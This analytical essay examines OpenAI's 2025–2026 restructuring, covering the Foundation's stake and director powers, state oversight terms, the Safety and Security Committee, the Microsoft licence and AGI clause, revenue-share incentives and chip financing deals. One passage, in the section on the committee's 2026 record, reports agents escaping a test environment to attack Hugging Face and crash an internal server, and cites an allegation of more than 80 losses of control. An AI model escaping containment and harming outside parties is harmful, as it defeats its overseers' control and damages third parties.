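It is hard to say how much of this Microsoft owed to its veto. According to the companies, it would have held 32.5% if its interests had been converted before OpenAI's recent funding rounds, so the drop to 27% mostly reflects dilution by new investors. But the old contracts capped its total return on those investments at $92 billion, or about $110 billion after one 20% increase. The new stake was already worth more than that and had no cap.

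Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, so Microsoft cannot choose any of them, even though its stake is slightly larger than the Foundation's.

### What the nonprofit gave up with the cap

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI described the additional equity as "significant" but gave no number. In exchange, the Foundation gave up its claim to all returns above the investors' caps.

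A rough calculation can compare the nonprofit's payouts under the old and new terms. According to figures David Schizer gave in court, target returns for all parties totaled $275 billion, including $6.08 billion for the nonprofit. If those targets had stayed fixed and the nonprofit had received everything beyond them, it would have received *V* − 275 + 6.08 billion dollars from a total payout of *V* billion, with *V* above 275. With a 26% stake and no warrant, it would receive 0.26*V* billion.

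| Total eventually paid out | Nonprofit under the old rule | Foundation with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $31 billion | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion |

The two rules give the Foundation the same amount at about $363 billion. It gets more from shares below that value and more from the old rule above it. The actual crossing point was probably higher, because Microsoft's cap was rising and new investors would also have been paid before the nonprofit. If the targets had grown to $500 billion, the crossing point would have been about $667 billion.

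Another advantage of shares is that the Foundation can sell some and spend the money now. It pledged $25 billion to health and AI safety, and by December 2026 its assets were worth $167 billion, making it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The old rule favoured the nonprofit mainly if AGI earned one company an enormous fortune, as OpenAI's founders had worried it might.

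Removing the cap also changed each side's incentives. In the earlier example of a cautious plan and a fast plan, the investor again prefers the fast one. The fast plan is still worth more to the nonprofit than the cautious one, but the difference falls from $150 billion under the cap to about $31 billion with 26% of the shares (26% of the $120 billion gap between the two plans' average payoffs). The nonprofit now has a milder version of the investors' incentive, which makes it even more important that its directors don't decide safety questions by looking at the share price.

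### What the attorneys general obtained

California's terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed on 27 October 2025. Delaware's statement matches them on nearly every point. Four groups of terms bear directly on safety.

The Foundation holds special Class N shares that give its board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove them, though the memorandum does not make that power exclusive. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or create new shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some acquisitions.

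On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider "only the Mission", which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary balancing duty of directors in a public benefit corporation.

The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board that oversees how OpenAI Group develops and releases models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the model meets OpenAI's standards for release. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security matters. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend its board meetings and gets the information its directors receive.

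The states also have monitoring rights. California must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, a cut in the Class N rights or a move out of the state. Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. The attorney general can hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to review the transactions that require notice.

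| Term | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Power over directors | The Foundation's board, by voting its shares; California, under the memorandum |
| Mission-only rule on safety | The Foundation and probably other large shareholders, in court; the states less directly |
| Committee's power to halt releases | The committee and the Foundation, under their contract with the company; California, under the memorandum |
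| Notice and meetings | California, under the memorandum; Delaware, for its own similar terms |

California can take a dispute over its memorandum with OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. Delaware issued a statement instead of signing a contract, so in a dispute it would presumably rely on its general authority over Delaware charities. Its attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

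The mission-only rule is the hardest to enforce. OpenAI promised California that the company's charter would contain the rule. Directors who ignored it in a decision would break the charter, but it is less certain that OpenAI would also have broken its promise to the state. Investors may be able to sue over the charter, but they have little financial reason to, because enforcing the rule would reduce their profits. That leaves the Foundation as the natural plaintiff, but most of its directors also sit on the company board whose decision it would be challenging.

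The right to notice is weaker than a veto. During the three-week notice period, California could ask a court to stop a sale, but it would need legal grounds. The memorandum also lets the Foundation's board decide whether the Foundation gives up its Class N shares, and the Foundation would lose its powers over directors if it did. The lawyer who signed for the nonprofit was a deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company, which shows how close the two organisations are.

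### The dispute over the change

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to support Musk's lawsuit. They argued that nonprofit control was central to OpenAI's mission, and that its leaders had used the structure to recruit people who might otherwise have worked elsewhere. Later that month, Not For Private Gain published its open letter against the December plan. Ten former employees and the economist Oliver Hart signed it.

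The letter argued that OpenAI's purpose was to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and that staying competitive was at most a means to that. If so, the nonprofit could not justify selling its control to raise money, because it existed to hold control over AGI. OpenAI had told investors since 2019 that they might make nothing. The letter argued that OpenAI was treating investors' discomfort as a reason to remove the restrictions, when it was a sign that the restrictions worked.

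OpenAI answered that a nonprofit does little good by controlling a company that cannot afford to train the best models, and that if the money went to rivals without such oversight, they would build AGI instead. It also argued that a well-funded Foundation could do a great deal for the public, and after May 2025 it could add that the nonprofit was keeping control. The funding argument is serious, since OpenAI does need enormous sums. But it has no obvious stopping point, because the nonprofit would have the same reason to accept when the next investor offers money on condition that OpenAI change something.

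Some of OpenAI's critics think legal structure makes little difference. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market". Lévesque argues that the cost of training AI forces companies with different legal forms to raise money constantly, and that they then resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the business.

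The dismissal of Altman in 2023 fits Weissman's argument poorly and Lévesque's better. The nonprofit's directors did use their control, but pressure from employees and Microsoft then led them to reverse the decision.

### The safety powers before and after

Most of the safety powers in the 2025 agreements already existed. OpenAI's board had defined the committee's authority in September 2024, and California's memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice". The attorneys general mainly preserved these powers through the restructuring and made them harder to remove later.

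| | Before October 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the company | A company under the nonprofit's board | OpenAI Group's own board, which the Foundation appoints |
| When the mission outranks profit | In all decisions | In safety and security decisions; otherwise directors balance interests |
| Who can halt a release | The nonprofit's board and its committee | The Foundation's committee, under a contract |
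| Investors' returns | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Uncapped; the Foundation has about 26% and a warrant |
| State oversight | General charity law | The same, plus notice, meetings and specific promises |

The final structure protects safety governance much better than the December 2024 plan would have, but less well than the 2019 structure did, mainly because the mission now has absolute priority only in decisions that count as "safety and security". The directors might treat some decisions that could affect safety as business decisions, such as how much computing power to give safety researchers or whether to promise a customer a new model by June. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security".

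Money can also influence a decision that is clearly about safety, because OpenAI's rule excludes investors' profits from the discussion but cannot easily exclude the company's need for investors. In the version of the earlier example where Alder gains $1.4 billion by releasing its dangerous model early, the rule would require Alder's directors to ignore the gain to shareholders and count the harm to the public, so they should wait. But a director could argue, without considering shareholders' interests at all, that Alder needs the sales to pay for its next model, and that the next model serves the mission. Her argument would be even stronger if an investor had promised $20 billion on condition that Alder met a sales target.

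The people who apply the rule matter as much as its wording. At first, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to add another, and in September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. That meant two of the Foundation's 11 directors were not on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year. The other nine owe duties to both a charity and a company with investors. OpenAI Group's board itself decides which of its directors count as independent. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

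### What the committee did in 2026

The best evidence on the committee's powers is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions the committee's requests for more information had also held up a release. He said nobody had pushed back.

This counts against the view that the nonprofit's control is only a formality. The committee asked for delays and got them, and each delay presumably cost OpenAI some revenue. However, Kolter did not say which models were delayed or for how long. The committee had held this power since September 2024, so one or both delays may have come before the restructuring. Lévesque could fairly reply that a short delay costs little, and that the real test is a long delay that puts a large investment at risk. No such case is publicly known.

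The committee's part in the most serious incident of 2026 is also unclear. In July, OpenAI agents meant to be confined to a test environment reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, staff had linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations three days later. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face only after the company disclosed it.

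A power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee's authority also covers development, so it could perhaps have demanded a pause in testing if it had known about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, so they may depend on managers for information as heavily as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to describe the committee.

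After the attack, OpenAI had the committee oversee its investigation, and slowed some training. In late September it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR attributed the decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). The delay is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up revenue for safety, though the company was under heavy public and political pressure at the time. It is weak evidence about the committee. Christiano was cautious about what he could achieve at OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

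The states have been more active than the Foundation, at least in public. In May, a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked Bonta to revisit the deal, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). In November he sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack. California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. California brought the case under its unfair business practices and public nuisance laws, which it could also have used against a developer that had no nonprofit or memorandum.

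A stock market listing would test the 2025 terms again. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026 (Scripps News, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the committee's contract will remain in force after a listing. If new investors demanded weaker Class N rights as a condition of investing, the Foundation's board would have to consent to the change, and California would have 21 days to respond.

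## The Microsoft–OpenAI licence, revenue share and AGI clause, rewritten in 2025 and 2026

When Microsoft agreed to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the two companies also changed the terms of Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology and its share of OpenAI's revenue, and they changed both again in April 2026. The second deal ended the AGI clause, under which Microsoft would have lost some of its rights once OpenAI built AGI. Microsoft now keeps its access to OpenAI's models however capable they become. But the second deal also capped the total revenue share OpenAI must pay Microsoft, so Microsoft has less reason to object if OpenAI delays a model.

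### Three versions of the contract

OpenAI (2025) listed the October terms in a short announcement, and OpenAI (2026) did the same for the April terms. Evidence about the older terms comes from press reports, court exhibits and the wording of the October announcement. For example, OpenAI wrote that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", which suggests that the earlier contract restricted this.

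In the table, Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and an API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Exclusive; reportedly until 2030 or until OpenAI declared AGI | Until 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Until 2032; not exclusive |
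| Licence to research methods | Not public | Until a panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that comes first | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Mostly on Azure | API on Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | On any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI pays Microsoft | Reportedly 20% of revenue, until AGI | The same share until the panel verifies AGI, paid over a longer period | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
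| Microsoft pays OpenAI | Reportedly 20% of Azure's sales of OpenAI models | Apparently the same | Nothing |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it, then a panel verifies it | Nobody, as far as the payments are concerned |
| Microsoft's freedom to build AGI | Apparently restricted | Free, alone or with partners, but with compute limits if it uses OpenAI's technology | Not mentioned |
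| Azure purchases | Microsoft could claim OpenAI's new computing contracts first | OpenAI buys another $250 billion; Microsoft loses its first claim | Microsoft remains the "primary" cloud partner |

The 2030 date for the old model licence comes from Marketing AI Institute's *What Counts as AGI?*. Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft* puts OpenAI's payments at 20%, but OpenAI has confirmed only that the percentage did not change in April. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by the technology news site The Information that Microsoft had also been paying OpenAI 20% of Azure's sales of OpenAI models.

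The companies reopened the contract in April because of a commercial dispute. OpenAI wanted to sell products on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft was concerned this could violate the Azure contract, according to The Decoder. Sam Altman and Satya Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves. In *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, Foley (2026) writes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, so Microsoft was largely approving what had already happened. Nothing in these accounts suggests that either company reopened the contract for safety reasons.

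### The history of the AGI clause

In July 2019 OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft rather than become a product company. The 36-page contract from that year became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. The wording is almost identical to the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

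The definition is hard to apply, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a system that writes software very well but can't repair a boiler outperforms humans at "most" valuable work. OpenAI dealt with this by giving the decision to its nonprofit's board. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes an OpenAI page stating that the board determines when OpenAI has attained AGI, and that such a system falls outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. The directors could therefore, at least on paper, deny OpenAI's largest investor rights to a system by voting that it was AGI.

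The companies reportedly added a financial test in 2023. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a summary of a December 2024 report by The Information, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion.

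The profit caps help explain the number. Microsoft's returns were capped at $92 billion, so the test roughly matched the point at which OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay Microsoft everything it was owed. This protected Microsoft from losing its licence before it had a realistic prospect of being paid. But the test had no connection to danger, so a model that helped people build weapons could fail it by earning too little.

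The test may also have left the clause with almost no practical effect. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so reaching $100 billion could take many years. If Microsoft's licence ran only to 2030, it would probably have expired before OpenAI reached that figure. But because the test referred to the "ability" to earn $100 billion, OpenAI's board could have argued that a new system met it long before the system had earned that much.

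Windows Central reported that during the negotiations over OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. If OpenAI had done so, Microsoft could have sued it for acting in bad faith, but might have gone without new models during a long lawsuit.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes this as taking the decision out of the sole control of OpenAI's board. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella showed no sign of sharing a definition of AGI. OpenAI declined to give The Verge further details for *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, shortly after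 Altman had called AGI a "hugely overloaded" term.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same" (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April, they announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley read this phrase as the end of the AGI clause. As far as is publicly known, the panel never considered a case.

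### Who gained from declaring AGI

If OpenAI sold $60 billion of services a year and paid Microsoft 20%, declaring AGI under the old terms would have saved it $12 billion a year. Microsoft would have lost that income and its licence to the new system. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration, while Microsoft was better off if it came late or never.

This was bad for safety even if everybody involved was honest, because the money at stake made a sincere warning less believable. If OpenAI's directors had concluded that a new system was too powerful to hand to a company that had never promised to follow the Charter, they would have declared AGI. Directors who merely wanted to save $12 billion would have done the same, and it would have been hard for Microsoft, a court or the public to tell which motive was behind the declaration.

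The clause could also have led OpenAI to declare AGI too late. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power and its next investment, and Microsoft would have strongly objected to losing its licence. Directors who remembered November 2023 might have decided that a system that outperformed people at 60% of valuable work was not yet AGI.

The October deal's expert panel would have protected Microsoft from early declarations of AGI, since it could have rejected one that OpenAI made for financial gain. It could not have prevented late declarations, because its job was to verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made. Under the announced terms, neither the panel nor a regulator could start the process.

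### What the removal of the clause cost

The most valuable part of the clause for safety was its limit on Microsoft's access, and the companies removed most of that limit in October 2025. Under the October licence, verification of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its revenue share and its access to OpenAI's research methods. But Microsoft would have kept its rights to the models, including those built after AGI, until 2032. The April 2026 deal then separated the revenue share from AGI too.

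The size of this loss depends on which version of the old clause is meant. Under the version on OpenAI's website, a nonprofit board could keep its most capable system away from its largest commercial partner. Among the other known contracts between developers and investors, only DeepMind's reported agreement with Google gave the developer comparable power over a system it had already built. Under the version with the $100 billion test, the directors might have had no such power until the licence was about to end. The loss is therefore serious in principle, but its practical effect is probably modest. The clause also never covered dangerous models short of AGI.

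Removing it also had a benefit, because OpenAI's directors can now say publicly that a system outperforms people at most work without moving billions of dollars from one company to the other. Regulators and others who rely on OpenAI's statements about its models' abilities have one less reason to distrust those statements.

OpenAI and Microsoft could have replaced the clause with a better one, such as a term suspending Microsoft's right to a model whenever OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had halted its release. This would apply to dangerous models of any capability and would not need a definition of AGI. Microsoft would probably object that OpenAI could abuse the term to hold back its best models, but the contract could address this by barring OpenAI from selling those models too. Neither announcement includes such a term.

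### Why a revenue share makes safety harder to afford

A revenue share is a percentage of sales, regardless of what the seller spends. Suppose a product earns $100 in sales and costs $85 to run safely, including testing and monitoring how people use it. The product is worthwhile, since it brings in $15 more than it costs. But if the seller owes a partner 20% of sales, it pays $20 and loses $5.

| For every $100 of sales | Safe version, cost $85 | Less safe version, cost $70 |
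|---|---|---|
| Profit before the partner's share | $15 | $30 |
| Partner's share | $20 | $20 |
| Seller's result | –$5 | $10 |

The seller can save $15 by cutting corners whether or not it has a partner. Without the revenue share, the safe version still makes money, and a responsible company can accept a smaller profit. With the share, the company must run the less safe version, withdraw a useful product, or lose money on every sale. At a 20% share, the safe version avoids a loss only if it costs $80 or less.

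The partner receives $20 from either version, so it pays for none of the extra safety. If the companies shared profit instead, the partner would receive $3 (20% of the safe version's profit) and the seller would keep $12, so the partner would in effect pay a fifth of the safety costs. Developers and investors may prefer to share revenue because it is much easier to measure than profit, which a developer could hide by moving costs around.

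Unlike the partner in this example, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, so it would bear $1.35 of the $5 loss and still gain $18.65 overall. It also sells computing power to OpenAI, so it may profit from safety work. If OpenAI runs a second model on Azure to monitor the first, Microsoft earns money from both.

In their February statement, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that the revenue share had "always included" revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. So when OpenAI delays a model, Microsoft can lose income from sales on its own cloud and on Amazon's.

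### How the cap and the 2030 end date change Microsoft's interest

OpenAI did not publish the cap. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) puts it at $38 billion, a figure The Information got from one person with knowledge of the arrangement. It is unclear whether payments made before April 2026 count towards the cap.

Suppose that they don't, and that OpenAI's revenue over the next four years is $30 billion, $60 billion, $100 billion and $150 billion.

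| Year | OpenAI's revenue | 20% of revenue | Payment under the cap | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| 2 | $60 billion | $12 billion | $12 billion | $18 billion |
| 3 | $100 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | $38 billion |
| 4 | $150 billion | $30 billion | $0 | $38 billion |

The payments stop after the third year. Without a cap, Microsoft would have received another $30 billion in the fourth.

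Now suppose OpenAI delays a model in the first year for safety reasons and loses $10 billion in sales. Without a cap, Microsoft would lose $2 billion for good. With the cap, it still receives the full $38 billion, but only $36 billion by the end of the third year. The other $2 billion comes in the fourth year, three years late. If Microsoft could earn 8% a year on its money elsewhere, this costs it about $0.4 billion, a fifth of its loss without a cap.

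If the delay comes in the fourth year instead, after OpenAI has paid the full $38 billion, Microsoft loses nothing from the revenue share.

This reasoning assumes that OpenAI will sell enough to reach the cap before the payments end in 2030. If its revenue were only $20 billion, $30 billion, $40 billion and $50 billion in the four years to 2030, Microsoft would receive $28 billion and never reach the cap. A delay that cost $10 billion in sales would then cost Microsoft the full $2 billion. Microsoft might reasonably wonder whether safety was the real reason for a delay in the last few months, because OpenAI could gain from it. If OpenAI held back a model from October 2030 to January 2031 and $10 billion of sales moved into the new year, OpenAI would keep an extra $2 billion at Microsoft's expense.

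| When a delay costs OpenAI $10 billion in sales | Microsoft's loss from the revenue share |
|---|---|
| No cap | $2 billion |
| Before OpenAI reaches the cap, if it will reach it by 2030 | About $0.4 billion, because payment comes later |
| After OpenAI reaches the cap | Nothing |
| If OpenAI will not reach the cap by 2030 | $2 billion |

Even under a cap, Microsoft would also have a reason to want its money early if it feared that OpenAI might go bankrupt. If it saw a 30% chance that OpenAI would fail before making up the missing payment, the second figure in the table would rise to about $0.9 billion.

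Analysts expect OpenAI to reach the $38 billion cap, and PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimates that it will do so around 2028. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030, which implies total payments of $135 billion without it. At a 20% share, payments of that size would require $675 billion in sales, and the capped payments would average less than 6% of those sales. The timing is less certain. According to Sacra, OpenAI projected a little over $13 billion in revenue-share payments for 2026 and 2027 together, mostly to Microsoft. To reach the cap in 2028, it would then need to sell about $125 billion of services that year.

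The cap can also lower the real cost of these payments to OpenAI. If OpenAI is sure to pay the full $38 billion, the $20 it pays on $100 of sales today reduces its later payments by $20. When that saving comes three years later, the real cost is only about $4, and the safe product in the earlier example is worth running. But OpenAI still has to pay the $20 now, and it is short of cash. PitchBook argues that without the cap, OpenAI could not cover its spending before its infrastructure bills peak. The cap may therefore help safety most by leaving OpenAI with more money in the years after 2028, provided that it doesn't commit the savings elsewhere first.

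Another April change, which ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI for selling OpenAI's models, works in the opposite direction. On $10 billion of Azure sales, Microsoft used to keep $8 billion before costs and now keeps all $10 billion, so it has more to gain from getting a new OpenAI model onto Azure quickly. OpenAI also loses more money if it stops selling a model that Microsoft continues to sell, because it no longer receives $2 billion from those sales.

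### What Microsoft earns from OpenAI

Microsoft recorded $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that this was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, and more than it made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. In the financial year to June 2026, Microsoft had recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI, "inclusive of revenue sharing payments", according to the filing quoted by Where's Your Ed At. The September quarter's revenue was over 40% of that amount.

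OpenAI probably accounts for most of Microsoft's AI business. Microsoft told investors that its AI revenue reached an annual rate of $37 billion in the quarter to March, up 123% in a year. Bloomberg assumed this growth continued and estimated AI revenue of about $34 billion for the financial year, with 70% of it from OpenAI.

Microsoft does not report its cloud sales to OpenAI separately from its share of OpenAI's revenue. KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader considers the split a key unanswered question, according to 杨's article *微软AI营收严重依赖OpenAI，营收占比或达70%* on a Chinese financial news site. Three months later, 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still described the details as unclear.

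OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion implies a revenue share of roughly $2.6 billion, or about 15% of the nearly $17 billion it reportedly paid Microsoft that year. Most of the rest was presumably for computing power. The revenue share also cannot explain much of the latest $10 billion. A share that large would require OpenAI to have sold $50 billion of services in three months, nearly four times its revenue for all of 2025.

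Microsoft earns far more from OpenAI as a supplier than it does from the revenue share. A three-month delay to a model's release might hardly affect Microsoft's cloud income, because OpenAI needs computing power to test and repair a model as well as to sell it, and has already promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. A halt long enough to threaten OpenAI's ability to pay could do serious damage to that income. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of the $625 billion in cloud orders that Microsoft had yet to fulfil, or about $281 billion. Microsoft therefore has a strong interest in preventing anything that would ruin OpenAI, whether a disaster or a safety decision.

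### Guardrails, compute limits and another AGI developer

Only one term of the October deal mentions safety. It says Microsoft's licence to models built after AGI comes "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies have not said what counts as appropriate or who decides. The phrase could mean that Microsoft must keep every safeguard OpenAI installs, or only that it must have some of its own. Like the old clause, it does not cover dangerous models short of AGI, such as Alder's. If no panel will ever verify AGI, it is unclear when the guardrails would begin to apply. OpenAI did not repeat the phrase in April.

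The research licence may matter more. OpenAI defined research as the confidential methods it uses to develop models and systems, and gave "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example. Microsoft had rights to this research until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft might therefore have had access even to a model that OpenAI kept internal. The definition excludes model weights, architecture and the code for running and adjusting a model, but only because Microsoft holds separate rights to those. The full contract may limit what Microsoft can do with an unreleased model, and a right to study such a model is much less dangerous than a right to sell it.

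Sharing research also creates another place it could be stolen from. If each company independently had a 5% chance of losing its secrets in a given year, the chance that at least one of them did would be 9.75%. But Microsoft's safety researchers might notice a flaw that OpenAI had missed. The two companies' joint reviews of GPT-4 relied on that kind of shared access.

The compute limits applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it. OpenAI probably wanted them to stop Microsoft from using OpenAI's own methods to compete with it, although they resemble a safety measure because a developer generally needs more computing power to train a more capable model. The limits were due to end when OpenAI declared AGI, which is when a safety limit would be most useful. OpenAI described the thresholds as "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train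 leading models, so they did not restrict anything Microsoft was likely to do in 2025. They could have mattered later, since if the limit were ten times the largest system of October 2025 and developers quadrupled their computing power each year, they would reach it in less than two years.

Other changes make OpenAI's models harder to withdraw. In October OpenAI gained permission to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they meet capability criteria that it did not publish. Nobody can recall such a model after its release. Since April OpenAI has also been free to license its technology to other companies and sell its products on any cloud. A cloud company that only runs a model for OpenAI should have to stop when OpenAI withdraws it, but a second licensee with rights like Microsoft's might not. Microsoft also cannot block a launch by refusing to host the model,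 because OpenAI can use another cloud. OpenAI's products must normally appear on Azure first, but the April terms waive this if Microsoft does not support the capabilities they need.

Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI may have the largest effect on safety in the long run. The company had long left most of its model development to OpenAI, but by July 2026 it was moving to a mix of in-house and third-party models, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). Microsoft can train its own models with OpenAI's technology, on its own computers, and nothing in the public terms gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee a say in when Microsoft releases them. If the committee considered a halt at OpenAI, it would have to weigh the risk that Microsoft, a well-equipped competitor, might overtake OpenAI in the meantime.

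The change has possible safety benefits. Microsoft employs its own safety staff, and now that it depends less on OpenAI, it has less reason to back OpenAI's chief executive if the board dismisses him again. OpenAI may also find it easier to refuse Microsoft's requests now that it can sell elsewhere. But the 2019 arrangement at least kept the most advanced work in one company, under a board that had promised to put safety ahead of profit. Under the new terms, Microsoft can continue that work by itself, outside that board's authority.

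## Chips, cloud credit and milestone payments, 2025–2026

Microsoft earns most of its income from OpenAI by selling the company computing power, and in 2025 and 2026 other suppliers made similar deals on a larger scale. Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom agreed to invest in or lend to developers that buy from them. Part of the money comes as milestone payments, instalments that the supplier releases only when revenue, installed capacity or another measure reaches a target.

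The developers have promised to spend much more in return. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for AI computing power at their maximum value. OpenAI accounts for $730.4 billion of the total and Anthropic for $671.5 billion. A developer that delays a model still has to pay for its contracted computing power and may also miss a target. But reliable financing could make a delay easier to afford.

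### The main deals

Most of the known terms come from securities filings. GeekWire reviewed Amazon's filings on OpenAI. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) review Anthropic's prospectus. *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, covers Broadcom's role.

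| Supplier and developer | Supplier's money | What releases it | What the developer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and OpenAI | $15 billion, then $35 billion | A stock market listing or an undisclosed milestone | $138 billion of cloud services, counting an earlier $38 billion deal |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | No new investment | – | $250 billion of Azure services, promised in October 2025 |
| Google and Anthropic | $10 billion, then up to $20 billion | Revenue over the previous 12 months, and conditions in other computing contracts | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
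| Amazon and Anthropic | $5 billion, then up to $15 billion | Computing capacity, in steps of $5 billion | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Broadcom and Anthropic | Up to $42 billion in loans | Rent falling due on Broadcom's equipment | A five-year chip lease worth $125.2 billion |

The size of Google's later payments is uncertain. Nolan (2026) reported that Google's April pledge was for up to $40 billion, with $30 billion of it depending on milestones. Zinner, working from the prospectus, puts the later payments at $20 billion, which falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses an option to buy shares in Anthropic's public offering.

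The agreements limit Google to 14.99% of Anthropic and Amazon to 12%, but each investor can waive its own limit.

### How Broadcom's loans work

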